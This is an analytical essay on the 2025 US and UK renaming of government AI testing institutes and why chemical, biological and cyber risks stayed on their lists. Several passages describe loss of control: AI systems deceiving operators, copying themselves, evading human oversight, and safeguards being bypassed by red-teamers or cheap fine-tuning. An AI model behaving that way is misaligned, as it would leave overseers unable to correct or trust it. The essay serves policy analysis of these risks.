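# The "demonstrable risk" line in 2025 US and UK AI policy, and why chemical and biological weapons stayed inside it

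## What the US and UK governments said in 2025

In 2025 the US and UK governments each removed the word "safety" from the name of the public body that tests advanced AI systems. Both kept chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyber-attacks among the dangers those bodies should look for. The US Commerce Department called such dangers "demonstrable risks" but did not define the phrase. People debating the policy have since often called risks outside this category "speculative", a word the department did not use.

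The two announcements differ most on whether AI systems might escape human control, but accounts of the episode tend to conflate them.

### The institutes and their vocabulary

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and put it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the abbreviation UK AISI covers both names. President Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration replaced it in June 2025 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since changed its name again, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for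 Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The two institutes' main tool is the pre-deployment evaluation, in which government staff test a model before its public release, with the developer's agreement. Neither institute licenses AI models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes an early evaluation, of a model that the company Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US and UK staff ran "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

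The methods vary in how much work they take. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists question sets that a computer can mark, "red-teaming" by specialists who try to break a model's safeguards, and trials of AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. UK staff found that language models' accuracy on one set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

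An attacker might find the same answers with a search engine, so a high score of that kind is not yet evidence of danger. The concept of uplift accounts for this by measuring how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. In its early work, the UK AI Safety Institute found that web search and language models often gave users about the same level of information. The models were more useful for coaching and troubleshooting on some specific tasks, but they made mistakes often enough that a novice might end up worse off.

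"Loss of control" is harder to define. In the weak sense, it means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that this includes a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a stricter test, that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, uses the strong sense, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a fuller wording from the same report, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems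 lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

The British government's definition fell somewhere between the two. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines loss of control as the risk that human overseers can no longer effectively constrain a system's behaviour. DSIT said its testers should look for a system's ability to deceive operators, copy itself without help, and adapt to human attempts to intervene. Testers can look for all of these abilities long before anyone has lost control in the strong sense.

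### Paris, Munich and a letter to Parliament

The first of the 2025 texts is US Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. The UK government had focused the 2023 summit on two dangers, misuse and loss of control. By the Paris summit, the series was becoming "less and less about safety", as NPR put it when introducing Shivaram's *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (2025). Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

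Vance (2025) spent much of the rest of *Remarks* attacking regulation. He said that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules serve the public or the companies. He criticised the European Union for making American firms police "so-called misinformation". He also promised that American AI would be free of "ideological bias", the Trump administration's term for political slant in AI output. His example was image generators that drew George Washington as a black man. Researchers, by contrast, usually use "bias" to mean unequal errors or unequal treatment between groups of people.

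In his speech, Vance did not mention chemical weapons, biological weapons or AI systems escaping control. Near the end he said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters". He did not say which concerns would remain. The security threats he named came from authoritarian governments abroad that had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and the capture of foreign data. The speech set a tone for what Washington did in June, but it did not include the later list of demonstrable risks.

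Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the UK technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the British institute's change of name. Britain had just joined the US in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) interpreted the institute's new mission as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. The text of Kyle's address shows that this interpretation fits well on speech and bias but poorly on loss of control.

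In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle started with what he called "real, tangible harms, happening right now." He said state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses in systems. Fraudsters had used live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call and stolen $25 million. Some people were using AI to help plan violent acts.

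That sentence is the nearest British equivalent of "demonstrable", and Kyle applied it to hacking, deepfake fraud and help in planning violence, but not to chemical or biological weapons. He discussed those later in the speech, under "the most serious emerging risks". The institute's scientists were studying AI's potential to help develop chemical and biological weapons and its use in cyber-attacks, and, he added, "They want to understand how AI could undermine human control." Only cyber-attacks appear in both groups.

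Kyle then told the conference that the institute's research showed "those risks are clear". His evidence was uneven across the three risks. Models had reached PhD-level performance on chemistry and biology question sets for the first time in 2024, and testers had found a way round the safeguards of every model they examined. Both findings bear on misuse, although a question set measures what a model knows and doesn't show whether it would help someone cause harm. On human control, he offered only a forecast that "novel risks will emerge" from systems working as autonomous agents, and he conceded that "We don't yet know the full extent of these risks." He still put the stakes higher here than anywhere else in the speech, saying that losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

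The press release that his department put out the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, contains none of this. It lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also contains the line that reporters picked up, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Misinformation and loss of control do not appear in it. Yet Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

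The difference between the speech and the press release probably explains much of the confusion behind the common account that both governments dropped loss of control in 2025. The speech contradicts the British half of that account, but a reader with only the press release could fairly infer it. Meyer gave an early and cautious version when he wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". His article first appeared on the evening of 13 February, US Eastern time, and its quotations from Kyle come from the press release.

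Kyle's letter to Parliament on 24 February also fits his Munich speech better than the press release. Writing to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) repeated a warning he had given in Munich and credited to the 2025 edition of the international safety report: risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the government "cannot afford to ignore them". The letter is milder than the speech ten days earlier and does not use the phrase "loss of control", but it addresses the same subject. The UK AI Security Institute's present programme also fits the speech better. Its research areas include alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control and autonomy, and the autonomy research covers whether AI systems can copy themselves and evade attempts to control them.

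The press release did not cover who would work on bias if the institute did not. In the letter, Kyle pointed to other DSIT programmes, in particular the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. He presented the exclusion as a division of labour within his department, though it is a separate question whether those programmes could do what the institute had done.

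In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This was only partly true. Weapons and cyber-attacks had been priorities from the start, but DSIT had also put biased outputs, systemic discrimination and large-scale disinformation campaigns among the institute's first testing priorities, and staff had done some of that work. In one experiment, they asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. Bias was perhaps a smaller part of the institute's work than weapons, and ministers removed it in February 2025.

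The contrast between evidence and speculation predates the second Trump administration. In her foreword to the institute's founding paper, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, promised that the institute would move discussion "forward from the speculative and philosophical, further towards the scientific and empirical". She intended it to do this through testing, which would still cover loss of control.

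### Lutnick's "demonstrable risks"

The US renamed its institute nearly four months after Munich, and apparently settled on the new name late. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep the word "safety" in the name, and a draft press release that gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before. The word had been dropped by the time of the announcement, which ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* dates to 3 June.

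The main text is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In it, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and his department set out CAISI's tasks. One was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". In these evaluations, CAISI would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

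The department did not define "demonstrable" or its opposite. The word could mean that the harm has already occurred, or that a tester can make a model display the dangerous capability. The preceding sentence of the statement uses "may pose", which sets a much lower bar. The words "such as" also make the three fields examples. The text would therefore support both an official who argued for testing loss of control because the list is open and a colleague who argued against it because the risk is not demonstrable.

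The statement does not mention loss of control, although US documents from 2024 had covered something close to it, called "system autonomy". The statement's closest wording is a task to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which the department limited to adversaries' AI systems. On misinformation, it likewise covers "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems, but not false content from American ones. In Munich, by contrast, Kyle had told his institute to test models "wherever they come from".

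Some observers saw more continuity than change. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities while paying more attention to commercial potential. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That seems right for weapons and cyber-attacks, but the statement gives no support either way for loss of control. The department left that risk out of its examples but did not forbid anyone to study it, so the American half of the common account needs softening. The center has since dropped the name CAISI and is now named for super intelligence, but its NIST page still carries the sentence on demonstrable risks, with the same three examples.

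The table below compares the main texts. "Absent" means only that the speaker or department did not raise the risk.

| Text | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber-attacks | Bias | Misinformation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, Paris speech, 11 February | Absent | Absent, apart from foreign regimes' capture of data | Named, as ideological bias only | Dismissed as "so-called"; foreign propaganda named | Absent |
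| Kyle, Munich speech, 14 February | Named, as an emerging risk | Named, as a present harm and an emerging risk | Excluded | Absent | Named |
| UK government, press release, 14 February | Named | Named | Excluded | Absent | Absent |
| Kyle, letter to Onwurah, 24 February | Named | Named | Excluded; left to other DSIT programmes | Absent | Named, as risks from "the models themselves" |
| U.S. Department of Commerce, Lutnick statement, 3 June | Named, as demonstrable | Named, as demonstrable | Absent | Absent, apart from "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' systems | Absent |

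## Why chemical and biological weapons stayed on the list

The US Commerce Department's June 2025 list of demonstrable risks has the same three fields, in the same order, as a memorandum President Biden issued in October 2024. Two of the three go back to his 2023 executive order. The UK institute had narrowed its work on misuse to chemical, biological and cyber capabilities by February 2024, a year before it changed its name. Both 2025 governments therefore inherited lists that already included chemical and biological weapons, and the question is why they kept these weapons while removing other items.

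### The American wording

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" as large, general-purpose AI models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; enabling powerful cyber-attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

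Three days later, Paul Scharre annotated this definition for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2023). He described all three examples, including the evasion of human control, as potential national security risks. He also explained that the definition refers to modification because companies train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, but further training costing a few hundred dollars can often undo this.

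Within the CBRN group, Biden gave biology special treatment. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers also had to share the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. That list did not include chemical weapons. Biden separately told NIST, which later housed the institute, to create benchmarks for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". The 2025 list has the same first two items and also uses the words "such as".

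A year later, on 24 October 2024, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) directed the US AISI to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of advanced models before their release. The tests were to cover "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". System autonomy meant a model's ability to carry out harmful actions without human direction.

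| Item | Executive order, October 2023 | Memorandum, October 2024 | Commerce statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Second of three examples | First in the list, as "cybersecurity" | First in the list, as "cybersecurity" |
| Biological weapons | In the CBRN example, with a lower reporting threshold | Second, as "biosecurity" | Second, as "biosecurity" |
| Chemical weapons | In the CBRN example | Third | Third |
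| Nuclear weapons | In the CBRN example | Left to the Department of Energy | Absent |
| Autonomy and evasion of control | Third of three examples | Fourth | Absent |
| Civil and human rights | Outside the definition, but a policy goal of the order | Added, "as appropriate" | Absent |
| Anything else | Open, through "such as" | Open, through "other risks as appropriate" | Open, through "such as" |

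The wording matches as well as the topics. "Cybersecurity" and "biosecurity" are kinds of protection, while "chemical weapons" are a threat, and a drafter starting afresh would be unlikely to mix them this way. Biden made the institute the "primary United States Government point of contact" for private developers, and the U.S. Department of Commerce made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government". Biden called for tests of capabilities that "might pose a threat to national security", and the 2025 wording is "may pose risks to national security". The drafter of the statement very probably worked from the memorandum, or from something based on it, removing "pre-deployment" and "safety" from the description of the tests and adding "demonstrable".

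Of the three items that disappeared, nuclear weapons are the easiest to explain. Biden had excluded them from the institute's work in the same sentence that set out its list, and gave the lead to the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the US stockpile. Proper tests of nuclear knowledge may need "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, and the institute's tests were unclassified. The 2025 statement names Energy among CAISI's partners and does not mention nuclear risk. This strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the old division of labour explains the omission. Nobody supposes that the department left out nuclear weapons because it thought them speculative, so its other omissions may not reflect that judgment either.

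The rights clause was probably dropped for political reasons. Biden had told the institute to address risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, and his examples included privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Neither Lutnick's statement nor Vance's Paris speech mentioned the clause, but both men have been publicly hostile to this kind of work.

It is hard to explain why the department removed system autonomy, which had the same standing in the memorandum as the three items that stayed on the list. Biden had also given the institute 180 days to test at least two models for, among other things, the ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and to automate the development of other dangerous models. The department gave no reason for the removal.

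### The British list

A few weeks before the Bletchley summit, the UK government was already citing biological and cyber-attacks as examples of misuse in its introduction to the event. It left wider harms to society to other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, but said it did not mean to minimise them.

The institute's founding paper, which DSIT published that November, was broader. Its first testing priority grouped biological and chemical science with cybercrime, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and the acquisition of weapons. Its second, societal impacts, covered bias and discrimination, and loss of control had its own heading. DSIT expected these interests to expand as the institute grew.

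The UK AI Safety Institute narrowed its work on misuse. In February 2024 it announced that it was "specifically focusing" on two strands: chemical and biological capabilities, and offensive cyber capabilities. Disinformation was no longer a separate strand, and persuasion now came under its work on autonomous systems, as something an AI agent might do to the people around it. Work on societal impacts continued under the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield.

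The institute also gave what is probably the clearest explanation either government has published for choosing these weapons. It picked areas that could cause "significant large-scale harm if left unchecked", where the risk was "both significant and plausible", and where it or a partner had expertise. The first two tests concern severity and likelihood, and the third concerns convenience. "Plausible" is a weaker standard than "demonstrable", and the institute did not claim that anyone had yet built a weapon with the help of a language model.

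By the time Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, its misuse programme had focused on chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyber-attacks for a year. He removed bias from its remit and added a team on criminal misuse, which the UK government said would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The research programme that followed is wider than readers of the press release might expect. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six fields: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last covers AI that manipulates or deceives people, which is close to the persuasion work in the founding paper. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that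 a government-backed body is best placed to tackle. It adds that its programme has changed with both AI capabilities and "government and international priorities", so by its own account politics has partly shaped its choice of research.

### Inheritance and its limits

The simplest explanation for both lists is that they covered work already under way. The two institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological and cyber capabilities before Biden issued the memorandum, so even the memorandum partly described what the US institute already did. By June 2025 CAISI had inherited test methods and working relations with companies, and its new leaders could keep both by changing very little.

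For the United States, the shared wording is documentary evidence of this continuity, but the only insider evidence comes from a single source, who described the early draft press release to Axios. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which researches epidemics and biological threats, also noticed the resemblance. In its guide to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, it observed that the plan's provision for testing advanced models agreed with both the CAISI press release and Biden's memorandum.

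The Trump administration has been willing to reuse its predecessor's ideas even after rejecting them. Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the rescinded order.

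A shortage of money and staff would also favor keeping chemical and biological weapons on the list. At the time of the June announcement, CIO Dive reported concern about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff. An agency in that position is more likely to continue established tests than to design new ones. Lutnick's views may also have helped. When cuts threatened the US AISI in February, Fortune (2025) remarked that gutting it would not fit well with the position he had taken. Neither report shows how anyone drew up the list, so both explanations are inferences.

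A more serious weakness of the inheritance explanation is that CAISI also inherited system autonomy, the fourth item on the old list, which was gone by June 2025. Inheritance cannot explain why officials dropped that item and kept chemical weapons.

### Weapons as the state's business

Unlike system autonomy, the surviving items were all government responsibilities long before anyone worried about AI. States negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, and they employ people to detect and defend against such weapons. The findings of a U.S. Senate bill from the 2023–24 session cite warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence community and officials from several other agencies that AI could help in developing biological, chemical, cyber, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sponsors choose findings to support their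 bill, so this is not neutral evidence, but it gives an idea of how many parts of the U.S. government already regarded these weapons as their concern.

The 2024 memorandum has the same pattern. Biden assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency and nuclear testing to Energy. For chemical and biological threats, he asked Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan classified tests together, in consultation with the Defense Department. He named only the institute for system autonomy. Several departments would therefore have reason to object if Commerce dropped chemical weapons, but no agency outside the institute had a similar reason to object if it dropped autonomy. This is an inference from the structure of the memorandum, and the division of work could have mattered even if no official reasoned this way.

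The timetable may have mattered too. The NSA had 120 days to develop its classified tests, and Energy had the same time to seek to develop its own. For chemical and biological threats, the agencies had 210 days to produce only a plan, which was due on 22 May 2025, less than two weeks before Lutnick's announcement. CAISI's unclassified tests were therefore further along than the rest of the American effort on these weapons, and no other agency was ready to replace them if they were removed.

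British officials openly argued that this testing was the state's responsibility. DSIT wrote in 2023 that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests need "access to very sensitive knowledge". A university can test a chatbot for biased career advice, but it can't check a model's answers against secret knowledge of how to make a nerve agent. Kyle strengthened the institute's links to defence in 2025 by having it work on dual-use science with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100 that includes weapons inspectors and people from the intelligence agencies. The article appeared more than a year after the renaming, so it is evidence of what kind of institution Britain has built, not of why Kyle chose its name.

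A subject does not always stay on the list because another part of government is also responsible for it. In his letter, Kyle (2025) treated other departmental programmes on bias as grounds for taking that subject away from the institute, whereas the existence of a defence laboratory for chemical and biological weapons was a reason for the institute and the laboratory to work together. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps the secrecy of the knowledge or how much political trouble each subject causes.

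### COVID-19, biosecurity groups and industry

Another possible explanation is the politics of COVID-19. President Trump and many other Republicans believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, which gave the administration an obvious motive to keep biosecurity on the list. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed an order restricting federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and Commerce published its list four weeks later.

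The timing of the two texts is weak evidence of a link between them. Trump's order was about laboratory research, while CAISI tests AI models. Biosecurity had been among NIST's AI tasks since 2023, under a president with different politics, and the pandemic cannot explain why chemical weapons also stayed. At most, the argument over COVID-19 made biosecurity harder to remove.

The administration's staffing decisions also suggest that biosecurity was not a deliberate priority. Four former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Biden's White House had ended with as many as 30 people working on biosecurity, and that the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned. Three of them said that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The officials spoke anonymously, but three of the four had served under both presidents, so their account is not just a partisan complaint. The July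 Action Plan still included checks on synthetic DNA orders and tests of advanced models, but keeping biosecurity in a document costs much less than employing 30 people to work on it.

In the same months, biosecurity organisations were commenting on the future Action Plan, after the government asked for public comments on 6 February 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (2025) was one reply, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sent another. Any effect on Commerce's list is guesswork, because they were writing to the White House science office about a different document, and all three items had been in Biden's memorandum months before they wrote.

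Industry also approved, though the statements on record all date from after the event. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the "continued emphasis on voluntary testing and evaluation", according to CIO Dive. In a statement that MacKenzie published, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's mission had survived partly because industry groups, lawmakers and the public supported it. Companies had good reason to like the arrangement, which gave them one point of contact and no licence to apply for. But the trade association praised the tests for being voluntary, and it could have said the same if the list had included system autonomy.

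### Growth and Washington

Britain's economic motive is on the public record. The UK government put the word "growth" in the title of its press release, in which it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In Munich, Kyle argued that security would help the economy because "businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them".

This explains why ministers wanted an institute that sounded useful to business, but it does less to explain their choice of risks. A bank considering using AI to sort job applications has at least as much reason to worry about discrimination as about nerve agents, so the argument from trust would have justified keeping bias on the list. Kyle gave a separate reason for removing it. He said the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians.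 On this view, weapons are a suitable subject because nobody disputes that they are bad. He also said that the new name matched what most people would expect of such a body, but offered no polling or other evidence.

Washington's influence can only be inferred, since no minister or named official has been quoted as giving American pressure as the reason for the changes Kyle announced. Fortune presented Vance's Paris speech and Kyle's announcement as parts of one trend towards putting innovation first. The two speeches were three days apart, which left little time to plan a new name, a new team and an agreement with a company. But ministers could have anticipated the American position, since Trump had won his election in November.

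Kyle ruled out work on "freedom of speech", which suggests that he had an American audience in mind. The subject did not appear in the founding paper or in the 2024 account of the institute's tests. The nearest subject was disinformation, which the institute had already stopped treating as a separate strand of misuse. Excluding freedom of speech therefore removed little or nothing from the programme, but it addressed a complaint Vance had made publicly three days earlier. The institute also had a practical reason to stay on good terms with Washington, because it relies on the voluntary cooperation of AI developers, and most of the leading ones are American.

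American politics may well have influenced the institute's new name and its disavowal of work on bias and free speech, but it can't explain why chemical and biological weapons stayed on the list. The institute had settled on them a year before Vance went to Paris, when Biden was still president. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". He had an interest in presenting the change as small, but the documents of 2023 and 2024 support his claim on chemical, biological and cyber risks. The British list also predates Lutnick's and, unlike his, kept the loss of human control.

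## The case for limiting government testing to severe security risks

Chemical and biological weapons may have stayed on both lists through inheritance and departmental habit, but a narrow remit could be the right choice even if officials arrived at it by editing an old memorandum. Its defenders have five arguments, which concern who may decide what counts as bias, what the state knows that others don't, how many people a failure could kill, what survives an election, and who else can deal with the remaining risks. Neither Peter Kyle nor Howard Lutnick made all five, and the fullest version of the argument from severity comes from outside government. None of the five depends on weapons risks being better demonstrated than the risks left out, even though the US Commerce Department summed up its policy in the word "demonstrable".

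### Scientists, politicians and censors

When Kyle said in Munich that the institute's staff were scientists and not politicians, he was making an argument about legitimacy. Whether a model is biased depends on what counts as fair treatment, and voters disagree about that. A government scientist who settles the question in a test makes a political decision without being accountable to voters.

His department later published some support for the premise. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) summarises four projects on bias that the department funded, and one of its lessons is that organisations must define a fair outcome before they can measure one. A team at the Open University, for instance, chose two measures for a model that alerts tutors to students who may need help. Statistical parity difference compares how often the model makes a given prediction about each group. Equal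 opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who go on to have the predicted outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and calculation can't determine which matters more.

Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship is more about their power than their expertise. Even if a test is voluntary, a company that wants good relations with Washington has a reason to change any model that a government institute marks down for misinformation. Officials would then have some influence over what the model tells millions of people. Few people mind that kind of influence when it stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. The argument relies on that consensus, so it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has ever helped someone poison people.

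Both versions of the argument are stronger objections to the government judging models than to the government measuring them, because a scientist can report a model's bias without deciding how much bias the law should allow. In another of the DSIT projects, the company Coefficient Systems gave nine language models sets of CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name. It asked each model to rank them 200 times for each of four jobs. The models showed racial and gender bias that varied with the job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post.

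Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw the same distinction from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk and leave society's decision-makers to settle how much of it to accept. Under that rule, the institute could have measured bias and let Kyle decide how much was acceptable. The rule applies to weapons too, because someone has to decide how much help from a chatbot is too much. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the White House that companies had received "no clear signals from government" about how much risk of misuse to tolerate.

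If officials did pass censorship off as national security, as Lutnick claimed, limiting an institute to national security would not prevent it from happening again. Vice President Vance also could not keep his promise of AI free from "ideological bias" until someone decided what counts as ideological. The British institute still works close to politics. In May, the trade association techUK (2025) reported that the institute was investigating whether AI could manipulate people's opinions.

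### What the state knows

The argument that this testing requires secret knowledge is easiest to make for Britain, where officials said in 2023 that only governments could run tests of this kind. Kyle wrote in his letter to Parliament that the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the defence laboratory. These partners know what real attackers try. The argument would hold even if secret files showed that AI had so far helped no attackers, because only people with access to the files could establish that.

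The Johns Hopkins center, which had worked with the US institute's consortium of outside experts, reported the same need among companies. Those without their own biosecurity staff struggle to decide which of many possible biological threats to test for, and they consistently told the center that government guidance would help. The center compared them to firms that sell synthetic DNA. In 2006 a Guardian journalist ordered a small fragment of smallpox DNA from one such firm. The fragment could not have produced a virus, but the purchase exposed gaps in the firm's checks. The DNA industry's trade association came to support screening, and government guidance on which customers and orders to check let firms focus their efforts. The center wanted the AI institute to help AI companies in a similar way, by providing ready-made tests for the few capabilities that matter most.

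A related argument is that safety and security work require different skills. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, because the two need different tools. In their example, a checksum, which is a short number calculated from a message, reveals accidental damage from a noisy line. An attacker who alters the message can recalculate the checksum, so protecting against deliberate changes requires cryptography and a secret key. They think a clear distinction would help funders direct money to the right specialists. Their argument suits an institute that employs code breakers and weapons inspectors.

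Lin and colleagues class both bias and misaligned goals as safety problems, not security problems. Applying their distinction would remove much of the work on loss of control from the institute along with the work on bias, whereas Kyle excluded only bias and kept loss of control. Lin and colleagues also warn that safety and security failures can cause each other, as when propagandists exploit a model's predictable bias.

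The argument from secrecy is weaker for the American center, because its assigned evaluations are unclassified. The state also has an advantage in testing for risks other than weapons. DSIT found that organisations trying to detect bias struggle, for legal and practical reasons, to obtain the data they need on people's age, sex and race. Unlike a university, a government can change the rules on such data.

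### Where one failure could kill many people

Both institutes are small. The British one, the larger of the two, has a staff of about 100. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in 2026 put its government funding at £360 million and its US counterpart's funding for that year at about $10 million. Neither institute can test for everything, so each has to rank the dangers, and an obvious way to do that is by how many people a single failure could kill.

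The Johns Hopkins submission of 15 March 2025 is the best statement of this view. The center accepted the new administration's preference for light regulation, calling it "advisable to avoid excessive regulations that attempt to eliminate all potential risks". But it asked for action on the misuse of AI to make weapons. It wanted the US institute "or its equivalent" to start with capabilities that could lead to a national or global mass-casualty event. Experts it invited to a meeting in 2024 had identified seven of these, including the design of new virus subtypes that evade immunity and of traits that let a pathogen spread between species. The center warned that if the government instead told companies to guard against biological risk in general, the companies might have to run several dozen slow and expensive tests.

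In the same document the center conceded that the models then available "do not yet present capabilities that could lead to high-consequence biological harms". It based its argument on the direction of progress and the size of the possible loss. With invented numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected toll as a hazard that reliably kills a thousand people a year. This reasoning applies to any plausible risk, even one that nobody has demonstrated, which I think makes it the most serious of the five arguments.

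Choosing risks by severity does not produce either government's list. The British remit includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are grave crimes but not mass-casualty events. Loss of control would rank near the top of any list based on severity, and Kyle called it catastrophic, but Lutnick's department left it out of its examples.

Severity can also be measured in more than one way. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that Starr separated societal risk, the chance of one event with many deaths, from individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. He observed that democracies have used both measures, while military organisations lean towards societal risk. A test for mass-casualty weapons covers only societal risk, so it would miss the kind of failure found in one of the DSIT projects. Researchers at King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting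 to predict cardiac arrest. Using more than 10,000 patient records, they found that it did worse for patients with little medical documentation, including some emergency admissions. A failure like that could lead to many separate deaths without any single mass-casualty event.

### Surviving elections

A testing body takes years to recruit specialists and win companies' trust, and a new government can undo that quickly. A defender of the narrow remit can therefore argue that the body should test only for risks that every party takes seriously, because the next minister could cancel a broader programme. This argument rests on political agreement, which may not match how well researchers have documented a risk.

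Ian Hogarth claimed that the British institute had focused on security from the start, which is the most favourable account of its stability. In a video report by Brooksl, Kyle similarly said he was changing the name to be honest with the public about the work the institute was doing. If they were right, the remit had already outlasted a change of governing party. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, had promised it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Hogarth's claim fairly describes where much of the effort went, but it is wrong if he meant that security had been the whole remit.

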